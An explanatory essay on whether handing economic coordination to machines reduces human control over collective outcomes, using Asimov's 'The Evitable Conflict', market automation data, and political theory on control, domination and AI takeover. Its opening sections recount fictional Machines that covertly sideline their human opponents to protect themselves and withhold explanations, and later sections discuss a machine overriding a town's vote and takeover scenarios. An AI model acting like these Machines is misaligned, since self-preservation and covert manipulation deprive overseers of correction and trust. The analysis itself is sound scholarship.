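# Does letting machines run the economy reduce human control over collective outcomes?

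## What is being handed to machines, and why does it raise a question about control?

Computer programs match buyers with sellers on stock exchanges, choose which power stations run, reorder stock for shops and set prices. People used to make these decisions, and handing them to machines raises the question of whether people lose control over their shared fate. That question is older than most of the software, and its best-known fictional treatment is in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). The book's last story, "The Evitable Conflict", also includes the reply that people never controlled the economy, so they have no control to hand over.

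The story takes place in 2052. Four giant computers, the Machines, each run the economy of one region of the Earth, and unemployment, famine and war have ended. Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 long tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a mercury mine in Spain yields less than it should. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, wants to know why. The engineers cannot check the Machines, because each generation of computers helped design the next, ten steps in all, and no human can follow the result. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the steel decision, its only answer is that the matter "admits of no explanation".

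Byerley suspects sabotage. Several of the executives involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines, and he thinks they are ignoring their instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, offers a different explanation, which she admits is a guess. She thinks the Machines detect disobedience in their data and adjust their next instructions so that the expected disobedience produces the intended result. In her view the errors are deliberate, and each removes an opponent from his position: a factory owner loses his plant to a competitor and takes a lesser job, the canal's engineer resigns, and a hostile company sells the mine. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm. Calvin thinks they treat their own destruction as the most likely cause of harm, so they quietly remove the people who might destroy them from positions of influence.

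If Calvin is right, Byerley says, mankind has "lost its own say in its future". Calvin answers, "It never had any, really." She says people were always at the mercy of the climate, of war and of economic forces they did not understand, and the Machines at least understand the forces. Byerley calls this horrible, and Calvin calls it perhaps wonderful. He thinks the Machines took away a say that people once had, however gently, while she thinks competent Machines have replaced the blind forces that used to control people. Even if Calvin is right about the history, whether her conclusion follows depends on what control is, which needs a separate argument.

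Nobody in the story forces anyone to obey the Machines. One regional official calls his Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without, and Byerley points out that the Machines have no means of enforcing their instructions. People therefore keep an override throughout, meaning a human decision that replaces or halts a machine's decision. On Calvin's theory, the override is worthless because the Machines have already taken its use into account. To do that, a system must predict individual executives closely and also run the whole economy around them, and most real delegation is quite different.

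### What people hand over

Economic coordination is the process that settles who produces what, with which resources, for whom and at what price, and in most cities nobody is in charge of it. For the bread in a city's shops tomorrow morning, farmers decided last year how much wheat to sow. Millers decided whose grain to buy, bakers how many loaves to make, hauliers which roads to use and shopkeepers how much to order.

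Suppose a shop manager used to count the unsold loaves at closing time and phone the bakery, but now lets a program place the order. This is delegation, which means letting a machine make decisions that people made before. It is still delegation if the manager can change the order, even if she does so every week.

The price of bread across the city and a week of empty shelves are collective outcomes, results that many people share and no one person produces. People delegate one decision at a time, but Byerley worries about the collective outcomes. Our manager can hand over her ordering and lose nothing she cares about. Yet if every shop in the city runs a program that doubles the shop's order at the first sign of a shortage, the shelves may empty even though nobody wanted that. Human managers can produce the same result by panicking together, which is a small example of Calvin's point.

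### Three arrangements under one name

"Machines running the economy" can mean several arrangements, and people give up different decisions in each. A single planner is one program that works out production for everybody. A market-clearing program takes bids and offers and works out the trades under rules that people wrote. Trading programs act for separate owners and deal with one another.

Under a single planner, somebody first chooses the objective function, the quantity the program is to maximize or minimize. For bread, this might be the number of households that go without. People and sensors then supply data on fields, mills, ovens and demand for bread. The program uses the data to plan which fields grow wheat, which mill receives it and how many loaves go to each district. People carry out the plan, or refuse to if the law lets them. As one of Asimov's officials puts it, "We feed it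 data. We take its results." Once people have set the goal and supplied the data, very little is left for them to decide.

But a planner, even one of his Machines, can take over only what a person or an instrument can turn into data. Experienced cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it. They cannot explain how they do it, so there is nothing to enter into the Machine, and the buyers keep their jobs.

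A market-clearing program gets much less to decide. Here is a small flour auction with invented numbers:

1. Three mills offer 100 sacks each. They will accept no less than €20, €24 and €30 a sack respectively.
2. Three bakeries want 100 sacks each. They will pay no more than €32, €26 and €22.
3. The program looks for the price at which most flour changes hands. At €21 only the cheapest mill will sell, so the bakeries get 100 sacks between them. At €31 only one bakery will buy, and the total is again 100. Anywhere from €24 to €26, two mills and two bakeries can trade, which makes 200.
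4. The auction's rule says to take the midpoint when several prices do equally well. Everyone who trades does so at €25, and the dearest mill and the most frugal bakery go home with nothing.

People determined the €25. The mills and bakeries chose their limits, and whoever runs the auction chose the rule, including the midpoint. The program did the arithmetic, and a clerk working by hand would have got the same answer. With thousands of participants, the clerk would take far too long, so people do come to depend on the program. But they can still read the rule, argue about it and rewrite it.

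With trading programs, each owner sets a private goal. A baker might tell hers to buy 100 sacks of flour a week as cheaply as it can and never to pay more than €30 a sack. The program then chooses when to buy, which seller to approach, what to bid first and when to walk away. The mill's program does the same from the other side. Each owner can switch off their own program but not the market, and no person or program has a goal for the overall price of flour. In that respect little has changed since people did the haggling, though they are now less involved in each trade and trades can happen much faster.

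Real systems mix these arrangements. On a stock exchange, trading programs send their orders to a market-clearing program. A supermarket chain may use something like a single planner inside the company while it buys and sells on ordinary markets.

### How far each had gone by late 2026

No country had one program planning its economy. The closest equivalent in everyday use was a large retailer's stock system, which counts sales, forecasts demand and orders stock for every branch to meet a target that managers set. It cannot control other firms, so suppliers can refuse its orders. A March 2026 retelling of Asimov's story in Deseret News listed supply chains, grocery prices and rents among the things that AI already manages or sets, but gave no figures. The practice is routine, but its extent is much less certain than in finance.

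Market-clearing programs are already well established. Many stock exchanges end the day with a closing auction that works much like the flour example. Such auctions made up 24.5% of on-exchange share trading in Europe in February 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a briefing from an exchange operator. The figure reached 46% on 27 February, when MSCI changed the make-up of its widely followed share indices. Outside the auctions, an exchange's program pairs each incoming order with the best one waiting in its order book. In Australia, order books handled 58.0% of share turnover by value in the first quarter of 2026, excluding auctions on the main exchange, according to the country's regulator in ASIC's *Equity market data for quarter ending March 2026* (2026). For the European Union, Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable*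 cites a regulator's estimate of roughly 75% to 80% between 2022 and 2025.

These percentages measure how orders were matched, not who or what sent them. A pensioner's order to sell 50 shares counts the same as an algorithm's.

Wholesale electricity markets across much of Europe and North America work on a similar principle, and some have since the 1990s. Generators submit offers, and the operator's program looks for the cheapest set of power stations that meets demand without overloading the lines. The program already makes these choices for a service that everyone shares, but people write the market's rules and control-room staff can intervene.

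Trading programs are just as established in finance, though good current figures for their share of trading are scarcer. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, at just over half of US share volume and 24% to 43% of Europe's. That estimate is undated, so it can't be used as a figure for 2026. Business Standard's *Trading with machine* (2025), an editorial on data from India's National Stock Exchange, reports that algorithms dominated every segment of the market. Yet Informist's *More stockbrokers moving to algo trade, says Association of NSE Members* (2026) describes a survey in which one in five brokers had no plans to adopt them. Both can be true if a minority of very active firms generates most of the orders. The sums at stake are large, with US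 share trading averaging $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026).

The newest trading programs are AI shopping agents, which are built on language models and choose and pay for goods on a person's behalf. By late 2026 they were on sale and working, but hardly anyone used them. Shoppers placed about $20 million of orders through agents using Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), which relayed a report in The New York Times. Stripe processed $40 billion of payments over the same days of 2025. The agent orders would be roughly one dollar in 2,000 of that total, though the comparison mixes two years and sets one wallet against the whole company.

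Other counts also show agents making a small share of purchases. Uber handled about 320 million rides and orders in a week at the end of October. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* put the number that came from agents at four, while Inc. Russia (2026) put it at about 500. Even the higher figure is fewer than two in a million. CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, found agents placing orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but making well under 1% of purchases. A large number of transactions can also involve little money. The same article cites 68.3 million agent payments over blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, which totaled $3.7 million, or about five cents each.

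Even so, daily spending by AI agents through Stripe's wallet rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November, Inc. Russia reported. Stripe did not disclose the starting level.

The totals are low partly because shoppers want to make the final decision themselves. In a January 2026 Gartner survey of 322 US consumers, 31% would let AI narrow down their choice of household supplies, but no more than 11% would let it make the purchase decision, even for cheap everyday goods, according to IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026). The answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. When Okta, which sells identity software, asked people whether they would let an agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed, 31% called that likely, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026).

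Companies also limit what shopping agents can do. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* explains that shops' in-house assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, leave final approval to the customer, while assistants that work across many shops may also pay. Digiday reported that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and that Amazon has blocked Meta's agent from its site. JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials. How much shopping people delegate therefore depends on retailers and banks as well as on the shoppers.

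Markets in which AI agents act for both buyer and seller were still mostly experimental. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents an open-source test environment where agents for consumers and businesses search for each other and trade. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which bargaining agents overspent or made unreasonable deals. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents in a laboratory economy needed energy to keep running, and they began to produce and exchange resources without explicit economic instructions.

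Beyond the experiments, there are only forecasts. Merchants surveyed for PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* predicted, on average, that agents would complete 13% of digital sales within two years. Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab goes much further in MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, where he describes billions or trillions of agents acting for every person, company, city and fridge. He says he does not know when this will happen, but suggests perhaps ten years, five or two.

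## What would it mean for people to control a collective outcome?

A shopper who gives an AI agent a list and a $100 limit still controls most of what it buys, even if she never sees the checkout page. A thermostat gives people similar control over a room's temperature. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, and a switch starts the boiler when the thermometer reads below 20 and stops it when the room reaches 20. If a window blows open and the room cools, the switch starts the boiler again. This control requires a goal (the dial), a reading (the thermometer), a lever (the boiler) and a correction whenever the reading strays from the goal. If any of these is missing, the room may still be warm, but only by chance.

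A person who sets a thermostat controls the temperature without operating the boiler, so she need not lose anything by letting the thermostat run it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that whole societies might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The person with the thermostat does still need to be able to change the setting, and to have some way of noticing if the thermostat breaks.

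Controlling an outcome takes more than influencing it. Shoppers influence the price of bread whenever they buy a loaf, and bakery workers influence it because bakeries need them, but none of them controls it. In *Democratic control*, Philip Pettit (2013) argues that people control their state only so far as their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. In his example, a pedestrian who stands in the middle of a crossroads waving her arms influences the traffic, mostly by causing chaos, whereas a police officer who does the same controls it by giving it a pattern.

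### When the goal belongs to millions of people

A household can agree to set the thermostat to 20 degrees, but a city's shoppers want cheap bread while its bakers and farmers want a price high enough to live on. No price counts as what "the people" want until some procedure, such as an election, turns their separate wishes into one choice. A different voting rule might turn the same wishes into a different goal.

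A single ballot hardly ever changes a result, so collective control can't require that each person be able to change the outcome. Pettit requires that people's influence be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". Roughly, each citizen has a share in it, it does not depend on anyone's goodwill, and it works. A shopper whose side loses a fair vote on bread prices still has her share, but she would have none if the bakers' guild counted the ballots and threw hers away.

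It's less clear whether people keep control if they set something up once and then leave it alone. *democracy setup and control* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, discusses citizens' juries, whose members are picked by lottery. Pettit counts these as a form of popular control, because people set the jury up to reflect what the population wants and would otherwise have set it up differently. The post objects that the population has no influence on the jury after that, and so does not strictly control its decisions. The objection seems stronger for a machine than for a jury. A jury disbands after its work and the town can convene another, but a planning program might run for decades on a target chosen by people who have since died.

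### Five tests

The thermostat's parts and the problem of disagreement give five questions to ask about any collective outcome:

1. Can people choose the goal? It may be an exact target or only a limit, such as a rule that no household goes without bread.
2. Does the outcome change when their choice changes? If the price would have been the same whatever they chose, their choice did nothing.
3. Can they tell what is happening and why? Bread may be dear because the harvest failed or because the millers have agreed to keep flour scarce, and the remedies are different.
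4. Can they correct it in time? A higher wheat price persuades farmers to sow more, but the extra grain arrives next summer, which is no help to anyone who is hungry now.
5. Whose choice counts, everyone's or a few people's? A dictator who fixes the price of bread controls it, and his subjects don't.

People who can't choose a goal, or whose choice has no effect, have no control. Poor information and slow correction weaken control, but they do less damage in quiet years, and people may not notice the problem until a crisis.

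Automation makes correction especially difficult. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's earlier division of a supervisor's job into five parts: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the work, intervening, and learning for next time. Monitoring suffers most as automation grows, because attention drifts and people get used to odd results. In the paper's example, an AI agent handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well do the work herself. Baum and colleagues propose that before the agent starts, she write rules, limits and conditions for when it should call her in, then inspect its records afterwards and revise the rules.

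This works for mistakes that people can undo, such as wrongly declining a meeting. For a food shortage, finding out afterwards may be too late, so choosing the right conditions for calling someone in matters much more.

### A town's food supply

Imagine a town of 1,000 households that votes each spring on the price of a standard weekly basket of food. Shoppers favour €40, while farmers and bakers favour €60. This year €60 wins. To see how far the food supply follows the town's choice, compare the price after that vote with the price that the same year and the same harvest would have brought if €40 had won. The control score is the change in the price as a percentage of the change in the choice:

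score = 100 × (price after a €60 vote − price after a €40 vote) ÷ (60 − 40)

Here are four ways of supplying the town, with invented numbers.

| Who or what settles the price | Price after a €40 vote | Price after a €60 vote | Control score | Households short of food after the €60 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather | €70 | €70 | 0 | 200 |
| A taxed market | €48 | €56 | 40 | 70 |
| A machine that obeys the town's target | €41 | €60 | 95 | 90 |
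| A kind machine with its own target | €50 | €50 | 0 | 10 |

In the weather case, the town has no tax, no granary and no road to anywhere else, so the harvest determines the price. In the taxed market, merchants set prices, and the town can influence those prices only through taxes and subsidies. The obedient machine plans the whole supply to reach the price the town voted for. The kind machine plans it to leave as few households hungry as possible, and nobody in the town can change that target. It keeps the basket at €50, a price that poor households can afford and that keeps the farms open.

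Control and welfare can move in opposite directions. If the town replaces its taxed market with the obedient machine, its control rises from 40 to 95, but 20 more households go short of food because the town gets the expensive food it voted for. If it then switches to the kind machine, its control falls to 0 and hunger nearly disappears. The amount of hunger in a town therefore doesn't show whether its people are in control.

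How much control a town loses depends just as much on what the machine replaces. If the weather used to determine the town's outcome, the town loses no control to the kind machine, and 190 households stop going hungry, but a town that had a taxed market loses 40 points of control. In Asimov's story, Susan Calvin replies as if humanity had always been like the first town, which is a claim about history.

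Suppose the town had voted for €50 instead. The kind machine would have delivered the price the town wanted, but the town would still have had no control over it. *power and luck* (2012), an article on how political theorists separate the two, quotes Brian Barry's definition of power as an individual's ability to change outcomes "in the direction he desires" from what they would otherwise have been. The townspeople would not have changed the price, so they would have been lucky. Keith Dowding, whom the article also discusses, says that people who predictably get what they want without trying have systematic luck, and people under a kind machine might have it for generations.

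The score measures only whether the outcome follows the choice. If only landowners could vote, the obedient machine would still score 95, even though most households would control nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar scale, from 0 for no meaningful human agency to 1 for strong human influence, and explicitly leaves open how influence is distributed among people. The paper also distinguishes low influence from a permanent loss of influence, which requires that people have no realistic way to regain it. If the town could vote every five years on whether to keep the kind machine, it would have a slow and crude form of control.

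### Why a kind machine differs from the weather

The weather and the kind machine both score 0, yet many people would feel differently about living under them. Pettit's idea of domination explains part of the difference. He wrote in 1997 that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see those interests. One party can dominate another without ever interfering, just as a rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes still holds the reins, in Pettit's comparison. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's definition to machines.

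A drought that starves people has no will to impose on them, whereas a kind machine that feeds them could choose to stop. Sparrow concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if those who hold it must justify themselves to the people below them, and those people can remove them if they fail to. He thinks humanity could not remove a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people in nearly every field.

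Sparrow argues that people depend on a machine's wishes whenever it could harm them if it wanted to, even if it was built never to want to. Fixing its wishes permanently is also risky, because its idea of people's interests might drift away from their own, and nobody could correct it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts that such domination would be so bad. He reruns Sparrow's argument with God in place of the machine. A perfectly good God would also have power over people that they could not resist or revoke, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that no such God exists. People who would welcome such a God therefore have to reject one of the argument's premises. The comparison has little force for people who would not welcome one. It also bears mainly on how much freedom from domination is worth, and gives no reason to think that people under a kind machine would control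 it. Someone could accept everything Luck says, choose the machine for the sake of the 190 households, and still put the town's control at 0.

An ordinary pricing program is far from superintelligent. If a town can switch it off right away and buy food some other way, the program does not dominate anyone. The firm that owns the program might dominate the town if the town has nowhere else to buy food.

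### Does a machine's gain have to be people's loss?

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that people could lose to machines:

- Domination, in his usage, means that machines have illegitimate power over people, the power to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power over people can be legitimate. He borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how a team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.
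- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

On Pettit's account, the kind machine would dominate the town. It would also disenfranchise the town, on the scale of one town's food, but it would incapacitate hardly anyone. A drought would incapacitate 200 households without dominating any of them. Bales describes a much larger case, in which people run most of the Earth and live well there while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those people would also be largely disenfranchised. But Bales would not count a world that followed one human dictator's whims as disenfranchisement, since a human would still be deciding. The question of whose choice counts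 therefore needs a separate test.

If machines gain power, it doesn't follow that people must lose it. Bales shows that the argument for this loss uses "power" in two senses. Power over others always has a loser, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But one person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do far more than before, and her patients can do more as well. The usual reason for expecting machines to gain power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, and this is a reason to expect them to gain power to do things, which others need not lose as a result.

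Letting machines run the economy could still reduce human control, because machines might use their abilities to get power over people or take resources that people need. Buying up a limited stock of metal, for example, leaves less for everyone else, although a new mining technique can leave more. Bales thinks the risk depends heavily on the scope of a system's goals. A program that advises on one share trade within the next minute has little use for more resources, but a program told to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more. He says that whether AI systems will have goals of the second sort is an open empirical question, and he calls the existing arguments speculative.

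Bales is mainly concerned with machines that seize power. He sets aside two possibilities closer to a delegated economy: that machines make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, and that many programs with modest goals together do serious harm. His distinction between power to do things and power over others is still useful in such an economy. A shop's program that gets better at forecasting demand has more power to fill the shelves, without reducing anyone else's power. A wholesaler's program that can withhold flour until the bakers accept its terms has power over the bakers.

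The final say over a single price is harder to share. If the town votes for €60 and the machine keeps the price at €50, only one of them can prevail, so the town loses the control that the machine gains. Yet the obedient machine is just as capable, and it more than doubles the control the town had over its market. Whether a machine's growing ability to manage a food supply increases or reduces the town's control depends on who can set the target.

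### Can an idea made for weapons fit an economy?

The debate about autonomous weapons already has a concept of control over machines, called "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and the term still has no universally accepted definition. The worry behind it is that a person may be involved without deciding anything, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

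*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently if they had been different. The paper's example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The program classified new pictures correctly, but only because the wolves usually stood in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. The kind machine that happens to choose €50 when the town votes for €50 is also right only by accident.

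The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. This condition can fail even when everyone means well. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

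As in the town, control is separate from welfare, so meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, while an efficient system that serves worthy ends may be under nobody's control.

Parts of the account apply quite well to an economy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the people in control to be far away in space and time, and to include legislators as well as operators. They count laws, training and institutions among the things to design. For a self-driving car, the relevant reasons include a society's traffic rules, and possibly not one driver's peculiar reading of them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and drone swarms, likewise spreads control across design, training, deployment and review. A single planner with a public target fits this account. The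 town can check whether the plan follows the vote and whether anyone understands the planner. Asimov's Machines would fail the second check.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system tracks be human and relevant, and they accept that people may disagree about which ones are relevant. In a car this disagreement is often manageable, since everyone on board wants to arrive alive. Disputes over the price of bread, however, are mostly about whose reasons should count. A planner that faithfully followed a dictator could meet both conditions if his reasons were the ones that counted.

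Markets raise a different difficulty, because each program can be under meaningful human control while their combined effect is not. For example, shops' ordering programs might empty a city's shelves by all reacting to a shortage at once. Each program may do what its manager wants, and its maker may understand it thoroughly and answer for it, but no maker was in a position to foresee the empty shelves. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that nobody had yet specified the general properties of a whole system that would help designers apply the two conditions in different settings. Baum and colleagues come closer to the problem when they separate immediate reasons from distant ones. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. But in their account, someone deploys the agent and can write her distant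 reasons into its rules. Nobody has that role for a whole city's shelves, unless a government takes it on by making law for everybody's programs.

An economy without software would often fail the tracing condition too. When shopkeepers phoned in their orders, no single person understood how the city's bread price came about or was prepared to answer for it. An untraceable price therefore does not by itself show that machines have taken control away from people. Showing that requires asking the same questions about the economy before the machines arrived.

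## Did people ever control the weather, markets and war?

Susan Calvin's claim that people never had control has respectable support, at least when it comes to markets. Long before anyone could hand an economy to a machine, writers on the left and the right said that the people who make up a market don't control it, though they drew opposite lessons from this.

In *The German Ideology*, a manuscript of the mid-1840s, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argue that the division of labour makes people depend on one another's work. Nobody arranged this cooperation on purpose, and its combined result looks to people like an alien force. Trade is only the exchange of things people have made, yet supply and demand gives some people fortunes and ruins others. It "hovers over the earth like the fate of the ancients", they write, borrowing the phrase from an English economist. They expected that after a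 communist revolution, society would regulate production and people would have exchange "under their own control again".

Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, accepts much of this description but rejects the remedy. The reasons one worker must change trades while another prospers are too many for any one mind to grasp. Hayek argues that civilisation grew because people submitted to the market's impersonal forces without understanding them, and that the only alternative is to submit to the "equally uncontrollable and therefore arbitrary power of other men". He doesn't think a planned economy would be easier to understand, because its director couldn't explain to a worker why he had to change jobs without explaining the whole plan. In Asimov's story, published six years later, the Machine gives much the same answer about steel.

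Marx and Engels disagree with Hayek largely about who would choose the goal of production. They write as if "society" could choose it, while Hayek thinks that in practice a few officials would. Hayek also disagrees with Calvin about the weather. He accepts that people have mastered the forces of nature to an astonishing degree, and objects only to treating society the same way.

David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) argues that people have been building powerful artificial agents since the seventeenth century, namely states and corporations. He says these work in much the same way whoever staffs them, which helps to explain how countries as different as Denmark and South Korea both became rich. He credits them with a large part in the rise of life expectancy and blames them for world wars. He calls their arrival the First Singularity, after the futurists' word for a moment when machines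 transform human life. He doubts that people can be sure of controlling states and corporations, but these at least consist of people and have never quite escaped their human origins. He worries that AI could change that.

*Behold the AI shoggoth*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2023), makes a similar comparison, arguing that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that served their makers and then rebelled, and people in the technology industry use them as a picture of whatever lies behind a friendly chatbot. In a blog post, *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi admits that the comparison is a "semi-crank notion" he has long held.

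Farrell (2023) makes a longer version of the argument in *Shoggoths amongst us* and adds democracy to the list. Each of these systems condenses more knowledge than any person could hold. For example, a battery maker needs to know the price of lithium, but not how it is mined. In nearly the same words as Calvin, Farrell writes that the drawback was that people found themselves "at the mercy of vast systems" that no individual could comprehend.

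All this makes a good case that nobody understands a whole market, and that someone who loses her job to one can do little about it alone. It doesn't settle whether people acting together can change the outcome, because people can control things they don't understand. Someone who sets a thermostat may know nothing about boilers. Farrell himself says that democracy, despite its monstrous side, let people organise against things they disliked and use the state to deal with them. Their record of success differs a good deal between the weather, markets and war.

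### Weather

Asimov wrote at a time when people were hopeful about rainmaking. In 1946 a chemist at General Electric had scattered dry ice into a cloud from an aeroplane and watched snow fall. From 1962 to 1983 the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. Winds dropped in some seeded storms, but researchers later saw unseeded hurricanes weaken in the same way, and found that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work.

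Calvin is right about steering the weather, although cloud seeding does work on a small scale. In January 2017, researchers in Idaho used radar to pick out the snow that their seeding had caused. The snow from three days of seeding held about 280 Olympic swimming pools of water. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the evidence in 2024 and found estimates of extra rain or snow ranging from nothing to 20%. Seeding also needs a suitable cloud, so it is least useful during a drought.

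People have become much better at predicting the weather. Aaron Clauset recounts in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson worked out how to forecast by calculation decades before anyone had a computer fast enough to make the method useful. By about 2019, a five-day forecast was as accurate as a one-day forecast had been in 1980.

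AI has since reduced the computing power needed for weather forecasts and improved them in some respects. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a machine-learning model into daily service in February 2025 and reported that it beat the centre's conventional model by up to 20% on some measures. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with a model that needs a tiny fraction of the usual computing power. This model improved forecasts of tropical storms' paths, though its first version was worse at predicting their strength. Small errors in measuring today's weather still grow over time, making forecasts of particular storms unreliable after roughly two weeks.

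People can't control a storm, but a forecast gives them time to get out of the way. Bangladesh shows how much this can matter. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, and another killed about 139,000 in 1991. Cyclone Sidr, also a very powerful storm, killed fewer than 5,000 in 2007, although the population had more than doubled since 1970. Between 1970 and 2007, the country built shelters and embankments and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from village to village. The comparison is crude because the storms came ashore in different places and at different tides, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large fall in deaths.

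Worldwide deaths from weather disasters also fell. By the rough counts available, floods, droughts and storms killed nearly half a million people a year in the 1920s, when the world had about two billion people. The World Meteorological Organization puts the yearly toll of weather disasters above 50,000 in the 1970s and below 20,000 in the 2010s. These totals miss many deaths from heat, which doctors often record under other causes. Researchers attributed more than 60,000 deaths in Europe to heat in the summer of 2022 alone.

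Protection also fails where nobody maintains it. When Storm Daniel hit the Libyan city of Derna in 2023, two neglected dams burst and thousands of people drowned.

Bad weather can ruin a harvest, but whether people then starve has depended more and more on what other people do. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, although by the economist Amartya Sen's figures the province had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime inflation had made food too expensive for labourers. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions, largely because officials seized grain based on false harvest reports that nobody could safely contradict. Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, which he attributed to governments there having to answer for the deaths. In Somalia, where there was little government to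 hold to account, drought and war killed about 258,000 people between 2010 and 2012. Monitors confirmed famine in parts of Sudan in 2024 and in Gaza in 2025, both during wars.

People are causing global warming, though they never chose it. The average temperature in 2024 was about 1.55°C higher than in the late nineteenth century, almost entirely because of greenhouse gases from human activity. Humanity has enormous influence over the climate but much less control, like Pettit's pedestrian at the crossroads.

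Governments do have some control over the climate, though. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. They can measure the temperature and they know what drives it, but they are weaker at correcting course. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, which is well above the goal but lower than the forecasts made before the agreement.

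Governments did far better with the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out almost all of the chemicals that were destroying it, and scientists expect it to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and they soon had substitutes, whereas nearly everyone burns fossil fuels. People can therefore control even the atmosphere collectively in principle, but it depends on how many of them have to change what they do and how much the change costs.

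### Markets

The worst slump on record in the United States began in 1929. Over the next four years, about 9,000 banks failed and the money supply shrank by roughly a third. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could have lent freely to the banks but mostly did not. In October 1931, during a banking panic, it raised its main interest rate from 1.5% to 3.5% to protect the dollar's link to gold.

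In 2008 and again in 2020, officials did nearly the reverse.

| | 1929–1933 | 2008–2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in US output | about 26% | about 4% | about 9% |
| Highest unemployment | about 25% | 10% | 14.8% |
| Time until output regained its earlier peak | about 7 years | a little over 3 years | a little over 1 year |
| Central bank | let banks fail and raised rates in 1931 | cut rates to near zero and lent widely | cut rates to near zero within weeks and lent widely |
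| Government | raised tariffs in 1930 and taxes in 1932 | about $700 billion for the financial system and nearly $800 billion of stimulus | about $5 trillion of relief over a year |

Three slumps in one country don't prove that policy made the difference, because the later shocks might have been milder. But it is hard to argue that the 2008 shock was milder than the one in 1929. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke compared the two crises month by month and found that world industrial output fell about as fast in the first year after the 2008 peak as it had in the first year after 1929. Output then recovered in 2009, while in the 1930s it kept falling for two more years.

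The 2020 slump is weaker evidence because governments had closed much of the economy themselves to slow COVID-19, and a business closed by order can reopen faster than one that went bankrupt.

The 1930s also offer a rough experiment, because countries left the gold standard at different times. Leaving freed their central banks to cut interest rates and expand the money supply. Britain and the Scandinavian countries left in 1931, the United States in 1933 and France only in 1936. Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that countries which devalued earlier generally recovered earlier. This comparison is similar to the one behind the invented town's control score.

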